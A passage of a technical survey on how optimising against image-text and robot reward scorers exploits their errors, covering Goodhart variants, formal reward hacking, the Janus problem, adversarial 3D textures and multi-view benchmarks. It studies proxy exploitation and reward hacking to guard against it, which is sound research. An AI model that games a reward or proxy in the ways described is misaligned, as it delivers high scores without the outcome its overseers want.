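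That proof does not apply to image-text scores, because a cosine similarity always lies between −1 and 1. A result that occurs once in a million attempts can therefore change the average score by at most two millionths. Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded rewards to prevent the problem. But they note that a bounded error can still behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters, so the bound alone doesn't determine what happens in a search of 2.5 million poses.

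*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to cases where true quality has a maximum. This suits poses, which can at best fit the text perfectly. The analysis still assumes that errors are independent of quality and can be arbitrarily large. With normal errors, the quality of the top-scoring candidate climbs towards the maximum as the number of candidates grows, but with heavy-tailed errors it returns to the average quality of a random candidate.

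Laplace errors, whose tails fall off exponentially, are an intermediate case in which quality reaches a plateau. If one pose in ten is right and the errors have a Laplace scale of half the difference between right and wrong poses, Gui and colleagues' formula implies that the winner is right at most 45% of the time, however long the list.

To check how heavy the tail is, Gui and colleagues suggest taking candidates known to be poor and plotting, on a logarithmic scale, the fraction that score above each threshold. A curve that keeps getting steeper suggests a light tail, a straight line suggests an exponential tail, and a curve that flattens suggests a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for language and found tails that looked mostly light. Image-text scores need their own test, using human judgments or a simulator to identify the poor poses.

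### Errors that are larger for bad poses

The assumption that errors are independent of quality may be more doubtful than the assumption that they have light tails. Gui and colleagues show that even normally distributed errors can make the top-scoring candidate worse than a random choice, if the errors vary most for poor candidates. At high enough scores, a wider spread of errors raises a candidate's chance of reaching the score more than better quality does.

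A made-up example shows how easily this problem can go unnoticed. Suppose half the poses are good, with quality 1 and scoring errors of standard deviation 1, and half are poor, with quality 0 and scoring errors of standard deviation 1.5. When the scorer compares a good pose with a poor one, it gives the good one the higher score 71% of the time. But good and poor poses are equally likely to score above 3. Above 5, poor poses outnumber good ones by more than 13 to 1, and the top-scoring pose out of 2.5 million is almost certainly poor.

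Averaging scores from three cameras would not fix this search. If ρ is again 0.3, averaging reduces both spreads by the same factor, so good and poor poses are still equally likely to pass a threshold of 3. Fewer poses pass (about 1 in 325 instead of 1 in 44), but a list of 2.5 million contains thousands that do, and the top-scoring pose is still very likely to be poor.

This pattern is plausible for image-text scores. The scorer's errors may well vary more for tangled or floating figures, because these resemble few photographs in the training data, while clear, ordinary poses resemble many. Missing evidence also makes the scorer's errors depend on the pose. From the front view, the scorer can greatly overrate a pose with the cube out of reach, but it can't make the same mistake about a pose in which the figure really holds the cube.

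Real reward models seem to fail this way only occasionally. Across 65 combinations of language task and reward model, Gui and colleagues found six in which the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average, all of them in code generation. But each pool held only 32 answers to a prompt, so these results are weak evidence about a search through millions. In simulations with one mildly heavy-tailed error, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall.

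### Beyond random noise

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three other variants of Goodhart's law, two of which fit mistakes in the humanoid study. In the extremal variant, optimisation reaches unusual cases where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Their example is a wind gauge that is accurate up to its design limit but reads too low above it. Photographs rarely show people hovering with their legs along the horizon, so looking seated can be a reliable sign of being seated in ordinary pictures but not in the rendered ones that a search finds.

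In the causal variant, an action changes the measure without the usual change in the goal, as when a teacher raises a pupil's marks instead of helping the pupil learn. Moving the cube out of shot to raise a plank's score is similar, because it doesn't improve the plank.

The adversarial variant requires another agent with its own goals, so it does not apply to an ordinary search over poses. It could apply if someone who knew the scorer designed objects or textures to fool it.

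The four variants respond differently to extra cameras. Averaging scores across views reduces random error that differs between them. It helps with an unusual arrangement only if that arrangement scores lower from another angle, and it has no effect on a trick that raises the score equally from every view.

### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

A stricter question is whether raising a proxy could ever lower the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

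$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards under the two functions. Suppose a robot should clean three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards two of the rooms is unhackable, because it never strictly prefers a worse result. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms.

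Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable proxy is almost impossible when policies can vary continuously. If the set of policies contains an open region, where a policy can change slightly in every direction, any unhackable proxy must either rate all policies equally or rank them exactly as the true reward does.

A scorer can rank every individual outcome correctly and still rank policies wrongly. Suppose three poses have true qualities of 0, 1 and 3 and scores of 0, 2 and 3. A policy that reaches the worst and best poses half the time each has an average quality of 1.5 and an average score of 1.5. A policy that always reaches the middle pose has a lower average quality, 1, but a higher average score, 2.

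Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, so it does not literally describe a humanoid with continuous joint angles, but their definition of hackability is still easy to apply. The one-view score is hackable because it ranks a pose with the cube out of reach above one in which the figure holds it. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable score may never be hacked, since training may never reach the bad policy. However, a search that scores every pose on a list will select a bad pose if that pose has the top score.

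Skalse and colleagues prove that some non-trivial unhackable proxy exists for finite sets of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from that theorem. Each policy has a list of how often it visits each state and takes each action there, and these lists, treated as points, must not all lie on one line. The theorem only shows that an unhackable proxy exists, which is no reason to think that a CLIP score is one.

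The same paper extends the idea to errors in a model of how the world responds to actions. It proves that on large sets of policies, an imperfect model almost always ranks some policy above another that is better in reality. On finite sets, the conditions that guarantee a safe reward do not guarantee a safe model. Errors in a simulator's physics can therefore mislead a robot that plans in it, just as errors in the score can, and more cameras inside the simulator would not reveal how its physics differs from reality.

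*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also finds that stronger optimisation can lead to worse outcomes. In its model, a sufficiently capable optimiser of a fixed proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. An optimiser with suitably limited capability can still improve on the present situation. A bad pose in a simulator is far less serious than a catastrophe, but the result supports stopping a search before it reaches the highest scores.

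### Why a good test result is not enough

Finding that a scorer's errors are small on typical poses is not enough to justify optimising it, because the search returns an extreme pose. In the worked example, the correlation between score and quality across typical poses is 0.71 with one camera and 0.81 with three. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a similar measure to define a proxy, as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a starting policy.

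In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently small expected error on the test data guarantees low regret. Regret is the true reward lost by following the chosen policy instead of the best one. However, for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret, because optimisation can move the policy to situations that are rare in the data. Penalties for moving away from the starting policy do not generally remove the problem.

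These conditions seem likely to hold for image-text scores. The scorer is trained mostly on photographs, but the search applies it to rendered scenes and picks out unusual ones. Suppose a scorer is perfect except on one in every million poses, and it rates those poses above all others. A test on 1,000 random poses has a 99.9% chance of finding no mistakes. A search over 2.5 million independent poses has a 92% chance of including at least one overrated pose, and it will then choose an overrated pose.

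Gui and colleagues therefore recommend measuring true quality among the highest-scoring candidates. They recommend using one part of the data to choose a limit on n and another to check that the limit helps. For the humanoid, this would mean checking the top few hundred poses for each task. If quality falls towards the very top of the list, a smaller search would do better.

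## Shaping 3D objects by gradient against image scores

A search over poses can only rearrange what is in the scene. All 2.5 million humanoids that Cachet and colleagues scored have one head, two arms and the same colours. Text-to-3D systems, which make a 3D object from a sentence, can also change shape and colour, so they have many more ways to raise the score without making the right object. Several research groups built such systems around CLIP in 2021 and 2022. Newer systems mostly rely on other models. The CLIP experiments are still a severe test of multi-view scoring, because they combine cameras on all sides with gradient ascent on hundreds of thousands of numbers.

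### How a sentence becomes an object

Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields*, represented each object as a neural radiance field, or NeRF. This is a small network that takes a point in space and returns its colour c and its density σ, which measures how strongly the point blocks light. To colour one pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera into the scene and adds up the colours at points along it:

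$$C=\sum_i T_i\left(1-e^{-\sigma_i\delta_i}\right)c_i,\qquad T_i=\exp\Big(-\sum_{j<i}\sigma_j\delta_j\Big)$$

Here δᵢ is the distance between neighbouring points, and Tᵢ is the share of light that gets past everything in front of point i. Every step is smooth, so a program can calculate how each pixel would change if the network's weights θ changed slightly.

The weights start out random. At each step the program picks a random direction around the object, renders a view I from there and computes the image-text score S. The chain rule then carries the gradient back from the score to the object:

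$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta}=\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\cdot\frac{\partial I}{\partial \theta}$$

The first factor is the effect of each pixel on the score, and the second is the effect of each weight on the pixels. The program moves θ a little in the direction that raises S, then picks another camera. Over about 10,000 steps, this amounts to gradient ascent on the multi-view score for a full circle of cameras. The network has about 280,000 weights, compared with the 31 numbers that describe a humanoid pose.

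### What the score produces on its own

When Jain and colleagues optimised only the score, the views scored well but looked wrong to people. Half-transparent blobs floated near the camera, and material filled the whole picture instead of forming an object. When the cameras were all near the front, the system tended to make flat shapes like billboards. A bird made this way looked realistic from the front but not from the side or back, much like the humanoid with the blue box. The results improved as the range of camera angles widened, and were best with the full circle.

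Using camera views from the full circle did not get rid of the blobs, so Jain and colleagues also restricted what the optimiser could build. They measured the effect on 153 captions using R-Precision, which is how often a scorer picks the caption an object was made from when given a render of it from a held-out view. They optimised the objects against CLIP B/16 and tested them with CLIP B/32, a related model trained on the same captioned images.

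The basic system scored 31.4%, against 77.1% for real photographs. Rewarding transparency, to keep the space around the object empty, did not help on its own because the optimiser spread thin material across the plain background. With random backgrounds alone, the optimiser built opaque walls that hid them. Combining the two measures raised the score from 25.8% to 44.1%. A better network brought it to 52.0%, and confining the object to a cube to 65.4%.

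The results also depend heavily on which scorer checks the objects. In the next table, each row is a scorer that shaped the objects and each column is a scorer that checked them, from a camera 15 degrees higher than the ones used in training. LiT is a similar model trained on 3.6 billion captioned images.

| Objects shaped with | Checked with CLIP B/32 | Checked with CLIP B/16 | Checked with LiT |
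|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 | 86.6% | 74.2% | 42.8% |
| CLIP B/16 | 59.8% | 93.5% | 35.6% |
| LiT | 59.5% | 66.7% | 88.9% |
| (Real photographs) | 77.1% | 79.1% | 75.2% |

Each scorer matches captions to objects optimised against it more reliably than to real photographs, while the other scorers do worse on those objects than on photographs. Changing the scorer revealed the problem, but moving the camera by 15 degrees did not, as expected if the error is shared across views.

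### Paint in place of shape

A second scorer is less useful if it misses the same faults as the first. In *DreamFusion*, Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022) rebuilt Dream Fields with their own 3D representation. Its objects scored 99.9% on the model used to shape them and 78.6% on CLIP B/32, where real photographs scored slightly lower. When they rendered the bare shapes without colour, the CLIP B/32 score fell to 1.3%, which is close to chance. Bare shapes are harder to recognise, but that can't explain all of the drop, because objects from their new system, DreamFusion, scored 42.5% on the same test.

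The optimiser had relied almost entirely on colour. A picture of a squirrel on a flat surface can look the same as a squirrel from some angles and in some lighting. DreamFusion therefore switches at random between coloured and plain white renderings while it shapes an object. The white renderings show depth that the coloured ones can hide, without adding any cameras.

Another way to prevent flat objects is to start from a finished shape. *Text2Mesh* (Michel, Bar-On and colleagues, 2021) takes an existing 3D model, such as a candle, and adds colours and small bumps to fit a text like "Candle made of bark". The program first renders the model from all around and uses the view with the highest image-text score as its anchor. At each step it samples five new views around the anchor and raises what is essentially their multi-view score. Using more than five views barely changed the results.

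Michel and colleagues found that CLIP gives high scores to many images that are just noise. When they ran the program on a flat sheet instead of the candle, the sheet got a high score although it had no candle shape. In another test, changing only the colours produced a flat, unrealistic surface that scored about as well as the full method's result.

### Augmentations and scorer ensembles

Text2Mesh depends on augmentations, which are random changes to each rendered image before the scorer rates it. Michel and colleagues used crops and perspective distortions, and without them the results had nothing to do with the text. This is probably because noise that wrongly raises the score often depends on the exact arrangement of pixels. Cropping or tilting the image disturbs that arrangement but leaves a real object recognisable. Averaging over altered copies therefore works much like averaging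 over cameras, and neither removes errors that raise the score in every image.

Lee and Chang (2022), in *Understanding Pure CLIP Guidance for Voxel Grid NeRF Models*, studied this systematically. They represented each object as a grid of small cells with a colour and a density, and tested three kinds of augmentation:

- Without any augmentation, the results were noise.
- Colour changes, shifts and blanked-out patches produced fitting textures, but scattered in space like dust.
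- Random backgrounds produced a more solid object, and combining them with the first kind made it match the text more clearly.
- Adding perspective distortion removed stray background textures from an apple tree, but made a plate of food look almost like a cartoon.

This evidence consists of example pictures, so we can't tell from it how often each augmentation helps. Augmentations can also make it hard for the optimisation to start forming an object. The grid stayed empty unless Lee and Chang added a term that pulled material into a sphere.

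Lee and Chang also compared five CLIP models as scorers. The largest, ViT-L/14, produced noise when used alone. They suspect that images that fool the scorer become easier to find as models grow. When they optimised the object against a smaller model first and added ViT-L/14 partway through, flowers and a bonsai came out in finer detail than with either model alone. A pizza came out worse, perhaps because different pizzas scored well with each model. An ensemble like this makes it harder to exploit an error that only one scorer makes, and researchers have tried the same idea with reward models for language.

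The third measure was to have a network generate the grid instead of adjusting each cell separately. Networks tend to produce smooth shapes, which makes fine noise harder to create. The table compares both versions with Dream Fields. All the objects were shaped using CLIP B/16.

| Method | Checked with CLIP B/16 | Checked with CLIP B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Dream Fields | 93.5% | 59.8% |
| Grid with separate cells | 90.85% | 83.01% |
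| Grid generated by a network | 98.69% | 88.24% |

The gap between the two scorers shrinks from about 34 points to 8 and 10. It isn't clear which change caused this. Dream Fields used random backgrounds but not the other two augmentations in the list, and the network version ran without perspective distortion. Both grids also score above the 77.1% for real photographs, even though Lee and Chang report that all three methods got the shapes of complex objects such as cats and zebras wrong. A high score from a second CLIP model is therefore weak evidence that the shape is right.

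### A face on every side

The cats and zebras had features repeated on several sides. Researchers call this the Janus problem, after the Roman god with two faces. Jain and colleagues had also seen it, and attributed it to using the same caption for every camera view.

A camel from the Text2Mesh study illustrates why this happens. Michel and colleagues scored an ordinary 3D model of a camel from all around, and the score ranged from 0.20 to 0.35 depending on the viewpoint. The less typical views of a perfectly good camel therefore pull down its average. An object that showed the camel's best side to every camera would average 0.35 and beat the real camel. In general, if S_k(θ) is the score from camera k,

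$$\max_\theta \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} S_k(\theta)\ \le\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max_\theta S_k(\theta)$$

The right-hand side is the value the optimiser could reach if each view could independently be the best possible picture. The optimiser can get close to this value by putting a face on every side.

This can happen even when the scorer judges every view correctly, since a camel's most recognisable side may well match the word "camel" better than its rear. No term in the average compares the views with each other, so nothing checks the number of heads. More cameras don't help, because each one adds another view in which a face raises the score. The humanoid search avoids this problem only because the figure's body is fixed.

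The Janus problem is best known from DreamFusion and its successors, which replaced CLIP with a diffusion model. This is an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. DreamFusion renders a view, adds random noise ε to it and has the diffusion model predict that noise, given the caption y. The difference between the predicted and the actual noise determines how the object changes:

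$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[w(t)\big(\hat\epsilon(z_t;y,t)-\epsilon\big)\frac{\partial I}{\partial\theta}\right]$$

Here z_t is the view with noise at level t, ε̂ is the predicted noise and w(t) is a weight. Descending this gradient moves the view towards pictures that are likely for the caption under the diffusion model. CLIP only rates how well a picture matches a sentence, so meaningless noise can score well. A diffusion model has also learned what pictures usually look like, so optimising against it is much less likely to produce noise. But it still handles one view at a time, and likely pictures of a dog show its face, so the gradient can favour a face in every view.

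Poole and colleagues therefore add "front view", "side view", "back view" or "overhead view" to the caption, depending on the camera's position. When they left this out, along with their other improvements, the system made a bulldog with several heads. That version of the system got the highest CLIP result on unshaded colour renderings.

The added words only partly help. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Viewpoint Consistency in 3D Generation via Structure Feature and CLIP Guidance*, made objects from 20 prompts with each of three systems, and found that 80% were inconsistent for DreamFusion, 75% for Magic3D and 80% for LucidDreamer. They attribute the problem to training images, most of which show things from the front. When they requested front, side and back views equally often, the diffusion model produced them in a ratio of about 2:1:1.

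Their remedy strengthens the influence of words such as "back", uses CLIP to skip any update that comes from a picture of the wrong side, and settles the basic shape before adding details. This reduced the rates to 35%, 35% and 30%. These rates are weak evidence about current systems, because with 20 prompts each object accounts for five percentage points, and all the systems ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old image generator.

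### Objects that a classifier misreads from most angles

The Janus problem comes from the way the average combines views. A search can also find errors that the model itself makes in nearly every view. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out to produce such errors on purpose. Their target was InceptionV3, a classifier that sorts pictures into fixed categories, not an image-text scorer. They picked a wrong category y′ for an object and adjusted its surface texture x to maximise

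$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\log P(y'\mid t(x))-\lambda\, d\big(t(x),t(x_0)\big)\big]$$

Each t is a random way of rendering the object, with its own rotation, distance, lighting and background. The first term is an average over views, like the multi-view score, but with the log-probability of the wrong category in place of cosine similarity. The second term keeps the new texture close to the original, x₀, where d measures the visible difference in colour and λ sets its weight.

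They did this for ten objects with 20 wrong categories each, then tested all 200 results on 100 newly sampled poses. On average, the classifier chose the intended wrong category 83.4% of the time and the correct one 1.1% of the time. With the original textures, it was correct 68.8% of the time.

The effect carried over to physical objects. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, then photographed each from 100 viewpoints. The classifier labelled 82% of the turtle photos as a rifle and 2% as a type of turtle. It labelled 59% of the baseball photos as an espresso and 10% as a baseball. It had classified the unaltered prints correctly every time.

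Testing from new angles would not have corrected these errors, because the search had selected textures that produce them from many angles. More views made the search harder, since a wider range of renderings generally required a more visible change to the texture. An ordinary pose search is much less likely to find such errors, because it can't repaint the object and isn't directed towards a chosen mistake. The experiment is best read as a warning that gradient ascent with free textures needs safeguards besides averaging over views.

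### What newer systems do

Text-to-3D research has largely moved away from CLIP as the main guide. *Text-to-3D Shape Generation* (Lee, Savva and Chang, 2024) describes a newer family of hybrid systems that learn from 3D data. Some train an image generator to take 3D structure into account, while others generate an image and convert it into a 3D object. Learning from 3D data tackles the Janus problem more directly, because the model learns consistency between views. DreamFusion's method is also still in use. *Harnessing the Power of Training-Free Techniques in Text-to-2D Generation for Text-to-3D Generation* (2025) builds on it and notes that the diffusion model and the type of 3D representation can be replaced.

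CLIP gradients are still useful for placing finished objects, which is closer to the robot's task. *COPY-TRANSFORM-PASTE* (Gatenyo and Fried, 2026) adjusts one object's position and rotation relative to another, and optionally its size, to fit a text such as "A candle sits inside a candle holder". Each of 2,000 steps averages the CLIP score over eight views. Two further terms, computed directly from the 3D shapes, pull part of the first object's surface towards the second and penalise overlap. Both terms grow stronger over three phases while the cameras zoom in. The program repeats the process from five random starting positions and keeps the best result.

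Gatenyo and Fried tested the method on 50 pairs of objects and rated the results with three scorers. Overlap is the share of the objects' combined volume that both occupy.

| Version | CLIP | ALIGN | SigLIP | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.3224 | 14.98 | 0.0380 | 1.12% |
| No text guidance | 0.3091 | 13.84 | 0.0372 | 0.99% |
| No contact term | 0.3214 | 14.72 | 0.0368 | 0.02% |
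| No overlap penalty | 0.3223 | 14.73 | 0.0376 | 1.77% |
| SigLIP guides instead of CLIP | 0.3145 | 14.42 | 0.0387 | 1.36% |

Removing the overlap penalty increases the overlap by more than half but lowers the CLIP score by only 0.0001. Without the contact term, overlap almost disappears, probably because many objects no longer touch, and the CLIP score again barely changes. Even with eight views, CLIP provides little information about contact, so it makes sense to measure contact from the shapes themselves. CLIP and SigLIP each score the placements they guided highest, as in Dream Fields. ALIGN, which guided neither version, scores the CLIP-guided placements higher.

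In a study with 47 people and 15 pairs of objects, participants chose this method's result as the best match for the text 85% of the time, against 8% for the runner-up. But they saw only one picture per method, so they could have missed errors in depth. Gatenyo and Fried warn that a placement can look right from all the sampled angles and still be wrong in 3D, and that "left of" and "right of" are unreliable when the camera moves.

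The closed-loop method of Baik and colleagues has a vision-language model judge several views together instead of averaging their scores. The model also checks whether objects pass through each other before it corrects the pose. On tasks that require both the right position and the right rotation, the method succeeded 46.4% of the time with GPT-5.2, compared with 26.3% for SoFar, the best earlier system.

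The extra views contributed little to this. In a test on 540 tasks, having the model judge the scene from only one view lowered success from 85.6% to 81.7% on position tasks and from 40.6% to 38.9% on the combined tasks. Removing the coordinate axes drawn on the object lowered success more, to 71.7% and 31.1%. Baik and colleagues explain that most of the tasks involve simple placements on a table, where the original view already shows enough. In a harder example with a book and a bookshelf, the model needed the other cameras to recover from a blocked view.

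The choice of model mattered much more. Success on the full set of combined tasks fell from 46.4% with GPT-5.2 to 26.7% with Gemini-2.5-Flash Lite and 22.8% with InternVL3-14B, although all three could use the same set of views.

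## Testing scorers on fixed recordings from different cameras

If a scorer rates two cameras' recordings of the same event differently, the difference must come from the cameras, apart from chance variation between runs. Tests on fixed recordings therefore isolate the effect of the view, which in a search is mixed with every other error that can raise a score.

### Angles that photographers rarely choose

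People photograph most things from a few habitual angles, and hardly anyone photographs a car from underneath. *Paparazzi* (Voigt, Hombeck and colleagues, 2023) tested how this affects CLIP by using it to search LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images. The top results for "airplane from the bottom" mostly showed the undersides of planes, but none of the top three for "car from the bottom" showed the underside of a car. Searching with a picture of a car's underside instead turned up dozens, so the collection does contain such pictures. CLIP's image encoder evidently places them near each other, but the sentence does not retrieve them.

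Voigt and colleagues ran a controlled test with 3D models of cars, airplanes, motorbikes, mugs and benches, rendering them from 1,002 camera positions spread evenly over a sphere. They used CLIP to rank the views by how well they matched a sentence such as "a picture of a car from the front", with similar sentences for the back, left, right, top and bottom. The top-ranked image was correct 4.4% of the time. CLIP treated a sentence that named a viewpoint much like one that named only the object.

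Training can fix much of this. Accuracy rose to 62.2% after training on 1,000 rendered images for each view of each kind of object, and to 81.1% when the training also contrasted the right view with random and easily confused ones. So the gap probably comes from CLIP's original training data and method, not from a limit on what its embeddings can represent.

The study tests one older version of CLIP on objects without surroundings. Its prompts also name the viewpoint, which a robot's instructions rarely do. But the viewpoint matters even when the prompt doesn't mention it, as the camel in the Text2Mesh study showed.

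### Reward models that learn from robot videos

Newer reward models learn from recordings of robots as well as web images. RoboReward gives each whole episode the single progress mark from 1 to 5 described earlier. Most robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues made failure examples by swapping a video's instruction for one the robot had not carried out, or by cutting the video off before the task was finished. Their two models came first and fourth among the 22 they tested.

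*Robometer* gives more frequent feedback, estimating progress between 0 and 1 for every frame. It also estimates whether the task is complete and, when given two videos, outputs a preference for one of them. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built it by training Qwen3-VL-4B, a general vision-language model, on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures.

For a successful demonstration with T frames, the target progress at frame t is t/T. This rule makes no sense for a failed attempt, so Robometer learns from failures by comparing them with better attempts at the same task. It also learns to give zero progress to a video of the wrong task. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in new recordings from three institutions. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around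 0 for a random order, was 0.64 for Robometer and 0.50 for the better RoboReward model. When Robometer was trained on progress targets alone, without comparisons or failures, it reached only 0.31.

Those recordings came from many camera angles, but the test did not compare a good and a bad view of the same attempt. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AnyviewMeter*, using simulation, where the true progress is known. They fine-tuned Robometer separately for each of four tasks, using cameras spread over a half-circle, and tested it on new attempts from cameras inside that range and up to 61 degrees outside it.

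The effect of an unfamiliar angle depended on the task. When the robot pushed a cube, the mean absolute error in estimated progress rose from 0.074 at familiar angles to 0.163 at the farthest ones. For inserting a peg, it rose from 0.059 to 0.112. For both picking up a cube and stacking cubes, the error was slightly lower at the farthest angles. An unfamiliar angle can still clearly show what is relevant to the task, and the robot's own arm can block the view from a familiar one.

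### The same attempt with and without the decisive view

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of missing evidence, RRM-Bench-1K, which is built from 1,117 videos of real robots. The robots were running learned policies on 52 tasks, so the failures were not staged. Up to three cameras recorded each attempt. Annotators labelled what happened separately from what each camera showed. They judged that 715 videos gave enough evidence to assess the task, 374 gave partial evidence and 28 too little.

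The progress label can go down as well as up. In one attempt at putting books back, the robot knocks the shelf over and the label drops to zero. A model that has learned to equate progress with elapsed time will miss this drop.

Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, seven general vision-language models and one model that chooses among fixed answers. They looked at every one-second step in which true progress changed and checked whether the evaluator's output moved in the same direction. About 90% of these changes were rises, so a model that always answered "up" would be right 90% of the time. To correct for this, they calculated an F1 score for rises and another for falls:

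$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For falls, the precision P is the fraction of predicted falls that happened, and the recall R is the fraction of real falls that the model detected. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Always answering "up" gives a Macro-F1 of 0.474, and a perfect evaluator would score 1.

In 347 of the benchmark's videos, the view provides partial or insufficient evidence, but another camera filmed the same attempt from a sufficient view. Each pair has the same events and correct answers. Of the 26 evaluators that could work from one camera, 24 did worse with the reduced view, 15 of them by at least 0.04. The table shows a selection of the results.

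| Evaluator | Sufficient view | Reduced view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.618 | 0.557 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.588 | 0.561 |
| Robometer | 0.582 | 0.527 |
| RynnValue-8B | 0.570 | 0.441 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.559 | 0.491 |
| SOLE-R1 | 0.494 | 0.498 |
| RoboReward | 0.254 | 0.189 |

RoboReward scored low on the test partly because it has only five grades. Its output stayed the same in 73% of the steps, and the test counts an unchanged output as a mistake.

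Even from a sufficient view, every evaluator in the table scores much closer to 0.474, the score for a constant answer, than to 1. A better view raises Robometer's score by 0.055, when the gap to 1 was 0.473. Missing evidence matters, but on these recordings most of the shortfall remains when the camera shows everything needed.

A successful attempt can get a low score when the camera doesn't show the outcome. In one recording, a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. The front camera shows every step, but the wrist camera faces the front of the drawer and doesn't show the bottle opener going in. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the finished attempt a progress score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera. Averaging the two gives 0.52, which wrongly suggests that the robot completed only about half the task.

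The evaluators had no way to report that the wrist view did not show enough, which would have been the sensible response. On 22 videos that showed no evidence about the task, six of the seven general models reported progress in 55% to 99% of the steps when they compared two frames at a time. When the models received the whole sequence of frames, their scores stayed almost constant. The benchmark counts constant scores as an error here, although they are a reasonable response to a view that shows nothing relevant.

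The instructions for comparing two frames required the models to answer +1 or −1 and did not allow them to abstain. The result therefore describes how people use these evaluators, and does not show that the underlying models cannot recognise missing evidence. A version of the test that allowed "cannot tell" as an answer would help show whether they can. For a robot that learns from the scores, the practical problem is the same either way, because the evaluator always returns a number that affects the reward.

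### Averaging views or processing them together

Liang, Lin and colleagues also gave some evaluators the other cameras' videos of the same attempt. The specialised models with a separate input for each camera improved. On attempts with three cameras, Macro-F1 rose by 0.072 to 0.101 for four versions of Robo-Dopamine, a model that compares the scene before and after a change, and by 0.048 for SOLE-R1. All five did better with a poor main view plus the other two cameras than with a single sufficient view. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views tiled into one picture, did not improve.

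The Robo-Dopamine figures probably overstate the value of extra cameras. The model is designed for three different views, but the one-camera test gave it the same picture for all three inputs, so part of the gain from adding cameras comes from using the model as designed.

When comparing frames in pairs, GPT-6.1 Sol, which doesn't have this problem, improved from 0.635 with one view to 0.727 with all three. It gained almost as much, 0.086, on attempts where each view was already sufficient on its own. The extra cameras cannot have supplied missing evidence there, so they must have helped the model interpret what it could already see. A majority vote over its separate answers for the three views scored about 0.05 less than giving it all the views together. But when four general models, including this one, scored whole sequences, the vote did better, so a model given all the views does not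 always combine them well.

The order of the cameras also affected the verdicts. On 18 attempts, the researchers swapped which camera supplied the main view and compared the result with rerunning the same input. For all seven evaluators tested this way, swapping cameras changed more verdicts than rerunning did. The share of steps with the same predicted direction was 0.10 to 0.49 lower after a swap than after a rerun. A physical event does not depend on which camera comes first, so these changes are evaluator errors. Reducing them would require averaging over camera orders as well as over cameras.

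AnyviewMeter gives the clearest comparison between averaging and joint processing. Tu and colleagues paired each test camera with a second camera that always stood in the same place. They compared one fine-tuned Robometer working from a single camera, the average of its predictions from both cameras, and a version that processed both videos together. These are the mean absolute errors in progress for test cameras at familiar angles:

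| Task | One camera | Two cameras, averaged | Two cameras, processed jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 0.1071 | 0.1066 | 0.0334 |
| Push a cube | 0.0736 | 0.0672 | 0.0330 |
| Stack two cubes | 0.1395 | 0.1450 | 0.0459 |
| Insert a peg | 0.0587 | 0.0515 | 0.0280 |

For stacking, averaging made the error slightly larger. Suppose the predictions from the two cameras are wrong by e₁ and e₂. Then

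$$\left|\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right|\le\frac{|e_1|+|e_2|}{2}$$

The average's error is never larger than the mean of the two cameras' errors, but it can easily be larger than the better camera's. The figures for stacking imply that the second camera alone had a mean error of at least 0.1505. Averaging helps most when the two cameras' errors have opposite signs and cancel, but here they mostly did not cancel.

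A poor camera can do more harm than this. In a small test with the original Robometer, before fine-tuning, Tu and colleagues measured the correlation between its predictions and true progress. The correlation was 0.788 for the best single camera, 0.434 when that camera was averaged with the worst one, and 0.501 when all five cameras were averaged.

### How joint processing works

From one camera, a cube resting on another cube can look almost the same as a cube standing behind it, so a model may have to guess which arrangement it is seeing. If the model turns each picture into a progress estimate before combining them, it averages two guesses and has already lost the details that would have told the arrangements apart.

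AnyviewMeter combines the pictures earlier. It interleaves the frames (camera A at time 1, camera B at time 1, camera A at time 2, and so on) and feeds them to Robometer as one sequence. Robometer is a transformer, a network that uses a mechanism called attention to let each part of the input draw on other parts. Normally each part can use only what comes before it in the sequence, so camera B's frame could draw on camera A's frame from the same moment, but not the other way round. Tu and colleagues changed this rule so that frames from the same moment can use each other, but not frames from later moments. They also stopped each frame from using its own progress summary, so the only summary it can use from the same moment is the other camera's.

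The model also receives the geometry of the cameras. For each small patch of an image, the system calculates the line of sight from the camera's position c in direction d and describes it by the pair (d, m), where m = c × d. These are called Plücker coordinates. Two lines of sight i and j can meet at a point only if

$$d_i\cdot m_j+m_i\cdot d_j=0$$

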